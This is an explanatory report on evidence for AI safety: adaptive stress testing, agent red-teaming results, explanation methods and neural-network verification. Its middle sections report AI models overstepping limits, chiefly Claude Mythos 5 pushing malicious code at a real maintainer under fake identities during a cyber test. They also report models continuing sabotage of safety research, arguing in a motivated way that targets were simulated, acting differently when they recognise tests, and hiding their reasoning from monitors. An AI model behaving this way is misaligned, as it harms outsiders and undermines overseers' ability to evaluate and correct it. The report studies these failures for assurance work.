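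Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities. Suppose one path to a collision needs a sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000, while another needs five mildly unusual pilot actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. The second path has a probability of (1/5)⁵, or 3.2 in 10,000, so it is more urgent, although an engineer listing dramatic faults might miss it.

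Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of warning systems that includes ACAS Xu. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried and spends more simulations on the promising branches. It controls the simulator only by setting the simulator's random numbers, so testers can use it on software whose internal workings they cannot see. In encounters with both one and several intruding aircraft, it was significantly better than ordinary random simulation at finding near mid-air collisions, and the ones it found were more probable.

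The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities in the simulator. If the simulated pilots follow warnings more faithfully than real ones, a path that begins with a pilot not following a warning will look rarer than it is. The most likely path is also only one of many, so its probability is not the total probability of an accident.

### Red-teaming general-purpose models

A simulated aircraft can do only a limited set of things, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, accepts almost any text, and no simple measure of distance separates a harmless request from a harmful one. Developers therefore rely on red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to make the model break its rules.

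*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition of this kind. Participants attacked 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf, in 44 realistic settings. Of the 1.8 million attacks submitted, more than 60,000, or about 3 per cent, led an agent to break a rule, for instance by opening data it had no permission to read. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 95 per cent. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

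*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is more directly relevant to tests that find few or no failures. They tested 12 published defences against such attacks, tuning their own attacks to each one. For most of the defences, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had reported their results honestly but had not searched hard enough to find these failures.

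Developers' safety documents contain similar statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", a very serious way around the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. An outsider can conclude little from this without knowing who searched, for how long and with what access.

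Other testers look for harmful behaviour that nobody has asked for. In one evaluation, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way against safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. The institute advised caution about these results because its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models were getting better at recognising tests.

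### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The institute's most striking finding came from a test meant to measure how well models could attack computer networks. It set models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

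In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The test itself was part of the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some runs had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried that solution in 7 of 10 such runs. But it also took prohibited actions in runs where the instructions were sound.

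Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than nearly all earlier Claude models, but noted that it sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals. The July runs showed that the earlier tests had not prepared anyone for how far the model would go, though they do not contradict the assessment outright, since they took place without the usual filters and on a very hard task. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

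The search itself also created a hazard. The institute noticed the activity afterwards, through general security monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." The institute has since tightened internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block a model's actions during a run.

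### What the replay changed

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in October, using a simulator with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced its misleading wording, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

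The clarifications changed Mythos 5's stated answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced attacks, but the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use such assistants. All of the bad arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, but had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

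They then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% of runs | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
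| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom offer different degrees of reassurance. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, so its figure might differ with an easier target or a more capable successor. The 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 may be too low because, in 153 of its 200 runs, the model ran out of room to process more text before the scenario ended.

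### When a model recognises the test

Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for stopping, but its score of zero has a different weakness, because a model may behave well when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but correctly named the test's purpose in 45 per cent of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, voiced the suspicion much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic has suggested better training may have contributed to their improvement. The institute says it cannot separate the effect of better training from that of better test recognition.

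Suppose a set of tests exposes a dangerous tendency 90 per cent of the time when the model does not recognise the tests, but a model with the tendency has an 80 per cent chance of recognising them and hiding the tendency. The real chance of detection is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. By the formula at the start of this section, an assessor who initially put the probability of the tendency at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 45 per cent after a clean result, rather than to the 9 per cent that would be justified if the model could not recognise the tests.

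Recognition can also inflate failure rates, because a model that treats its environment as a simulation may attack more freely than it would in the real world. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate what it would do to real targets. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such failures as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5's output described real targets as simulated.

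Anthropic also examines a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which signs of recognising a test were linked to a concrete choice. The share is 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect on those choices, which an assessor needs to know to estimate *d*. One way to find out would be to suppress the internal signs of recognition, rerun the same scenarios and compare how often the model misbehaves.

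## Explanation: evidence about why a model decides as it does

A model's test score does not show why it behaved as it did. Looking inside the model for signs that it recognises a test is one way to find out. In safety assurance, such an explanation can expose a right answer reached for the wrong reason. For example, the shuttle's network might detect pedestrians in its test images by the striped crossing under their feet, and then miss someone who steps out elsewhere. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that the features it highlights drive the output. If it highlights the crossing, an engineer can check it by erasing the crossing from the image and seeing whether the detection disappears.

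Finding the cause of a failure is harder, because a highlighted region does not show which repair would work. The test of a diagnosis is whether removing the supposed cause also removes the failure, including on new examples. An operator or accident investigator checking a single decision needs an explanation that helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Only an experiment with people can measure whether an explanation does this, since a perfectly faithful one, such as a list of 10,000 exact numbers, could still be useless to them.

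### Imitating the model around one input

Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) use a much simpler model to imitate the original near one input, without examining the original's internal workings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs each copy through the classifier and records the probability of the label being explained. It then fits a linear formula to these results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.

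If *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ the list of ones and zeros showing which patches are visible, *f*(*z*) the classifier's probability and *π*(*z*) the weight for closeness, LIME looks for the coefficients *w* that minimise:

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w* · *z*′]²

The formula is limited to a few non-zero coefficients so that a person can read it. A coefficient of 0.4 for a dog's head means that hiding the head lowers the probability of "dog" by about 0.4, as long as the formula fits the model well. It cannot always do so. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no choice of patches will explain the label, because the colour covers the whole image.

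Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On new web pages the classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6 per cent, but reached 69.0 per cent on the web pages. A developer relying on the test score would have chosen the worse classifier, but most people with no expertise in machine learning chose the better one after seeing explanations of both.

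In a further experiment, similar volunteers marked words for deletion from the worse classifier. Three rounds took each sequence of volunteers just under 11 minutes in total. The retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, which the volunteers had never seen, so the experiment was a real test of their diagnosis.

Ribeiro and colleagues provide weaker evidence that explanations help people check decisions. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because every student saw a bad classifier, we cannot tell whether the explanations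 improved their judgement or just made them more suspicious. To support a claim about operators, a study would also have to count the good decisions they wrongly rejected under the time pressure of the real job.

### Why two runs can disagree, and what BayLIME changes

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so each run uses different data. Using more copies reduces the disagreement between runs but takes longer, because the classifier has to process each one. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that one large image classifier could process only about 100 copies in 20 seconds. With that many copies, three runs on the same photograph of a Bernese mountain dog gave noticeably different explanations. The user also chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance. This choice can reverse an explanation, and nobody has a reliable way to make it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*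 (2019) also warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting the simple model.

BayLIME adds information from before the run, which statisticians call a prior. It might come from explanations of similar inputs, a different explanation method or a tool that analyses the model directly. For a single feature, the estimate of importance is a weighted average:

importance = [*λ* / (*λ* + *m*)] *μ*₀ + [*m* / (*λ* + *m*)] *β*

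Here *μ*₀ is the prior estimate, *β* is the estimate from the new copies, and *λ* and *m* are their respective weights, expressed as numbers of samples. Suppose the prior estimate of a patch's importance is 0.6 and counts as 200 samples, while two runs of 100 samples each give 0.3 and 0.9. The combined estimates are 0.5 and 0.7, so the gap between the runs shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the resulting feature rankings agreed. LIME's rankings agreed very little when it had fewer than 200 samples. BayLIME produced much more consistent rankings with an informative prior, but did no better than LIME without one.

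Agreement is a weak test, though, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner would pass it. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used traffic-sign classifiers containing a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has trained into a network and can trigger with a particular pattern. Because the pattern causes the wrong answer, the correct explanation is known. They scored each explanation by dividing the area shared by the pattern and the highlighted region by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. BayLIME averaged slightly higher than LIME, with 0.406 against 0.385 on one network and 0.637 against 0.599 on the other. They concede that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", so anyone offering BayLIME's output as evidence must also justify the prior.

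### Ranking pixels as if they were lines of code

Programmers have long used statistical fault localisation to find bugs. They run many tests and rank each line of code by how much more often it runs in failing tests than in passing ones. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) adapts the idea to pixels in a tool called DeepCover.

DeepCover makes 2,000 copies of an image with random pixels hidden. It hides fewer pixels in the next copy if the network's label changes and more if the label stays the same, which keeps the two outcomes roughly balanced. For every pixel, it counts how often the label stayed the same and how often it changed, both with the pixel visible and with it hidden. A pixel ranks highly if, for example, the label stays the same in 80 per cent of the copies that show it but only 20 per cent of those that hide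 it. DeepCover then starts from a blank image and restores pixels in order of rank until the network gives the original label again. The restored pixels are the explanation. They are sufficient for the label but not always the smallest sufficient set, because finding that set would take far too long.

To test DeepCover against a known answer, Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 unrelated images that networks then labelled "red panda". The region DeepCover identified overlapped the pasted part by at least 0.5, on the same measure as in the backdoor test, in 76.7 per cent of the images. The next best method, Extremal, achieved this in 70.7 per cent. The ranking depends on how precise the user needs the region to be. When the required overlap was at least 0.7, another method, RISE, succeeded on 25.7 per cent of the images and DeepCover on 9.8 per cent.

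DeepCover also produced an example of a network giving a correct label for a doubtful reason. The network labelled a photograph "cowboy hat", but the pixels that sufficed for the label showed the wearer's face. Sun and colleagues take this as a flaw in the network. They are probably right, but an image can have several sufficient sets of pixels, and the hat alone might also have been enough. An assessor could settle this by testing the network on faces without hats and hats without faces.

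### Tests that explanations can fail

Saliency maps colour each pixel of an image by how much it matters to the output, often using the gradient described earlier. They are quick to make and often look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

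When the network's weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map as before, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The outlines of a bird were still visible because guided backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. Some other methods produced maps that looked similar to the originals even though their positive and negative values had been scrambled. A reviewer who approves a map because it neatly outlines a pedestrian may therefore be relying on edges in the photograph rather than evidence of how the model decides.

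*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that a method's result on the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The result also depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), one of several detectors stood out for failing the test with the same explanation method. A developer therefore has to run the test on the actual model and task, and cannot cite a pass on a different model or task.

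An explanation can also be unreliable when the image changes slightly. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) searched for changes too small for a person to notice that either altered the map greatly while the label stayed correct, or made the label wrong while the map still looked normal. The table gives the correlation between the original map and the worst one found, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0.4 counted as inconsistent. Adversarial training means training the network on adversarial examples.

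| Images | Label still right | Same, after adversarial training | Label now wrong | Same, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Small photographs of objects and animals | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Faces | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The correlations of 0.85 and above are more worrying for an investigator, because a wrong answer would come with an explanation that looks normal. Adversarial training helped in every row but reduced accuracy somewhat. No explanation method did best against both problems.

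These are worst cases from a deliberate search. Huang and colleagues also estimated how often random changes of the same size would transform the map while leaving the label correct. The average, taken on a logarithmic scale, was about 2 per cent for the digits and 4 in 10 billion for the faces. Ordinary camera noise may therefore be harmless even to a map that an attacker could change. A changed map may also be correct, because the network may actually have reached the same label by another route.

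### Reading the inside of a language model

Researchers studying general-purpose models have concentrated on the internal units, or neurons. For years most of them thought single neurons were too hard to interpret, because one neuron might respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the neurons' activity into features that are easier to interpret. This network can introduce errors, and the usual summary scores often don't show whether its features reflect anything the original model has learned.

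Several results from 2026 support returning to neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing the causes of an output takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

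The following month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported research at Anthropic on what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron looks muddled if judged only by its inputs, because it responds both to a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and to the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off, which gives better evidence than a plausible label. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

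That last finding matters for safety because a readable neuron is only one part of a computation. Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few matter at any moment, and predictable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested sparsity in 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each had to keep, for each word or word fragment, to predict almost as well as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so an auditor of a larger model would have more to read. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work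 on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

None of these percentages is a detection rate. To support a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour, developers would have to plant such behaviours in copies of it, let auditors search without knowing what was there, and report how many the auditors missed. This would estimate *d*, the chance that a search finds a fault that exists, although a behaviour that arose by accident might be harder to find than a planted one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports a step towards such a test, in which examining neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into open models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

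### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, but the same model generates it, and it may leave out what drove the answer. In the simulated attack scenarios described earlier, Mythos 5 rarely wrote that the scenario might be a test, yet it could often name the test's purpose when researchers asked afterwards. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question, so the difference does not measure how often the model concealed a suspicion.

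Written reasoning may be becoming less reliable as evidence of why a model decides as it does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This ability does not prove that a model reasoned silently in a given case, but it does mean that written reasoning with no sign of bad intentions is weaker evidence that there were none. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards monitoring internal activity and tracing the causes of incidents.

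A developer who wanted to rely on a model's written reasoning could test it by adding a known influence to a prompt, such as a hint at a wrong answer, and checking how often the reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 50 of 200 such cases, the lack of any mention of an influence would be very weak evidence that it had no effect. The developer could also alter a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changed to match. The developer would need to repeat both tests for each new model and on tasks as serious as those in the safety claim, since a model may report a harmless hint more readily than a reason for breaking a rule.

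### Does assurance need explanations at all?

Xiaowei Huang writes in the later slides that certification needs "not only correct classification but also correct explanation", and illustrates this with a cowboy hat. Elsewhere in the same slides, explanation has the smaller role of communicating with stakeholders, while certification provides the information about safety. On that second reading, an assessor could certify a system without explaining its decisions.

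The argument for relying on tested behaviour is that the safety objective concerns outcomes. If the shuttle misses no more pedestrians than its target allows, people on the road are equally safe whatever features the network uses. Regulators approve medicines based on trials even when nobody knows how the medicines work. Explanations can also do harm, for example when a reviewer approves a model because of a neat saliency map from a method that ignores the model's weights.

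Whether test results are sufficient evidence depends largely on how well the tests represent future use. The classifier of online posts had excellent test results for a bad reason, and knowing that reason gave a better forecast of its performance on web pages than the results did. Developers still needed a behavioural test on those pages to confirm the forecast, and the explanation showed them which test to run. Where an organisation can sample the conditions of use thoroughly and notice when they change, test results could support a claim about failure rates without any explanation.

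Behavioural evidence is much weaker when the claim is about something that behaviour can hide. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined open models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a model could fail an exam on the subject and still contain what an attacker wants to recover. Claims that the knowledge is gone, or that a model which recognises tests would behave equally well without them, therefore need evidence from inside the model. It is reasonable to require this evidence, but current methods for examining a model's internals are better at finding a problem than at showing there is none. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can confirm it with a few photographs, but an explanation that shows no problem may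 have missed one.

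## Verification: evidence from mathematical proof

Searches and explanations can miss a fault because they examine a limited number of cases. Verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range, although some standards also use the word for testing. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value may rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, the number of possible photographs has 1,466 digits. That is too many to test, but for some networks a computer can prove within a couple of minutes that the network gives them all the same label.

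### Turning a network into constraints

Most of these proofs concern local robustness, which is robustness around one chosen input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, define it as follows. Let *x* be the input, *λ*(*x*) its correct label, *G*(*x*) the set of altered inputs under consideration, *X* the set of valid inputs and *f*ᵢ the network's score for label *i*. The network is robust at *x* if:

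argmaxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*′) = *λ*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *G*(*x*) ∩ *X*

Usually *G*(*x*) contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount *ε*. A verification tool searches this set for an adversarial example, an image *x*′ that violates the property because a wrong label outscores the correct one. The tool proves the property if it shows that the conditions for such an image contradict each other.

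To do this, a solver needs the whole network as a list of equations and inequalities. The weighted sums inside a network are already in that form. The difficulty comes from the units that process them, most commonly rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Tjeng and colleagues describe each ReLU with a switch *a* that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input *z* lies between *l* (below zero) and *u* (above zero), its output *y* satisfies:

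*y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *a*), *y* ≤ *ua*

When *a* = 1, the first and third conditions force *y* to equal *z*. When *a* = 0, the second and fourth force *y* to be zero. Problems that mix ordinary numbers with switches like *a* are called mixed-integer programs, and engineers have had software to solve them for decades.

Every switch can double the number of cases, so the solver should remove as many as possible. If it can show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative over the region, the unit needs no switch. With tight values of *l* and *u*, fewer units need one. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated these values for all valid images instead of only those in the region, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. With the faster version, they determined whether each test image of one handwritten-digit classifier had an adversarial example within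 0.1 per pixel, and 4.38 per cent of the images did.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2*x*)

Suppose *x* is a sensor reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and safety requires *y* to be at most 0.3. Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries the range of *x* through the network one step at a time. Over this range 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.2, as does the second. Their sum is therefore at most 0.4, which is too high to prove that *y* stays within 0.3.

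The property may still be true. A sum of 0.4 would need both units to reach 0.2 together, but the first does so only at *x* = 0.6 and the second only at *x* = 0.4. Interval bounds treat the units as if they could vary independently. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes the problem:

| Range of *x* | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 |
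| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

*y* stays below 0.3 in both halves, which together cover every permitted reading, so the property is proved. In this method, called branch-and-bound, the tool calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, discards each part it can prove, and keeps splitting the rest. It can split the input range, as here, or split on whether a particular unit is on or off. If the requirement had been *y* ≤ 0.1, the tool would have stopped when it tried *x* = 0.4, because the actual value of *y* there is 0.2, which violates the requirement.

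A better bound can make the split unnecessary. When *z* is between −0.2 and 0.2, its ReLU is at most 0.5*z* + 0.1. Adding this linear bound for the two units gives 0.5(2*x* − 1) + 0.5(1 − 2*x*) + 0.2, which simplifies to 0.2 because the *x* terms cancel. Linear bounds work here because they preserve the relationship between the two units' inputs, where one falls as the other rises. The best current tools combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and run many branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

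A method that only propagates bounds is incomplete, so it may return "unknown" for a property that is true. A complete method always reaches an answer given enough time, but may stop without one if it has a time limit.

### Guarantees from random noise

Exact methods need the network's weights and become much slower as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs neither the weights nor an analysis of the layers, but it certifies a different classifier built around the original. To label an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common label.

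Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the most common label has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within a distance *R* of the original:

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Distance is measured as in the search for adversarial examples described earlier, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under it to the left. The result holds because moving an image slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that no network could give them very different votes. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of the small photograph, a change of that size is about one and a half brightness steps in each.

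Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from perhaps 10,000 noisy copies and use a lower limit that they can state with, say, 99.9 per cent confidence. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that unlucky sampling has produced a false certificate. This chance does not depend on which images the system will meet, so it is not a failure rate in use.

The certificate also does not apply if the product runs the original network without the noise, and using the noise takes thousands of runs per camera frame, which might be too slow for the shuttle bus. The certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, so a pedestrian mislabelled as a lamp post keeps that label throughout the certified region. Huang has extended the technique to systems that learn by trial and error, where the certificate covers the reward they collect under disturbance.

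### From 45 small networks to a competition

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system mentioned earlier, was the first substantial test of exact methods on a real safety function. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. In a prototype, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave unexpectedly between any two tested points.

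*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how a tool of the same name checked these networks. Earlier tools could handle 10 to 20 hidden units, but each of these networks had 300. In the worst case, that means 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units being on or off. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Reluplex lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution, then repairs them. It splits a unit into its two cases, on and off, only after repeated repairs fail. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

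Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the tool ran out of time on four more. They also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and retraining was meant to remove it.

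Nine years later, the annual competition for verification tools included 186 problems on the same ACAS Xu networks. Three of the thirteen tools solved them all, with less than two minutes allowed for each problem, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

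| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Returns to a stable state | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a region | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robust to pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
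| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Robust to pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Robust to pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robust to changes in one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94 per cent applies to a selected set of problems and does not estimate how many properties of a typical product someone could prove. The people who propose the problems also filter them, removing those that are too easy and sometimes those with known counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the figure is 91 per cent. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled all 18 problems on the largest network but only 123 of 200 on the transformers, which have a more complicated design but fewer than 80,000 parameters.

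Certified accuracy is more informative about a single network. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness. One network trained with certification in mind had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 per cent on small photographs and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent against changes of up to two brightness steps out of 255. A similar network trained to withstand eight steps had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. For the first network, 6.6 per cent of the images remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so some of the gap may be due to slow proofs rather than real weakness.

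### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verification tools are large programs and have bugs. The competition recorded 1,135 incorrect results, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of them, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The winner had one incorrect result, the second- and third-placed tools, Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94.

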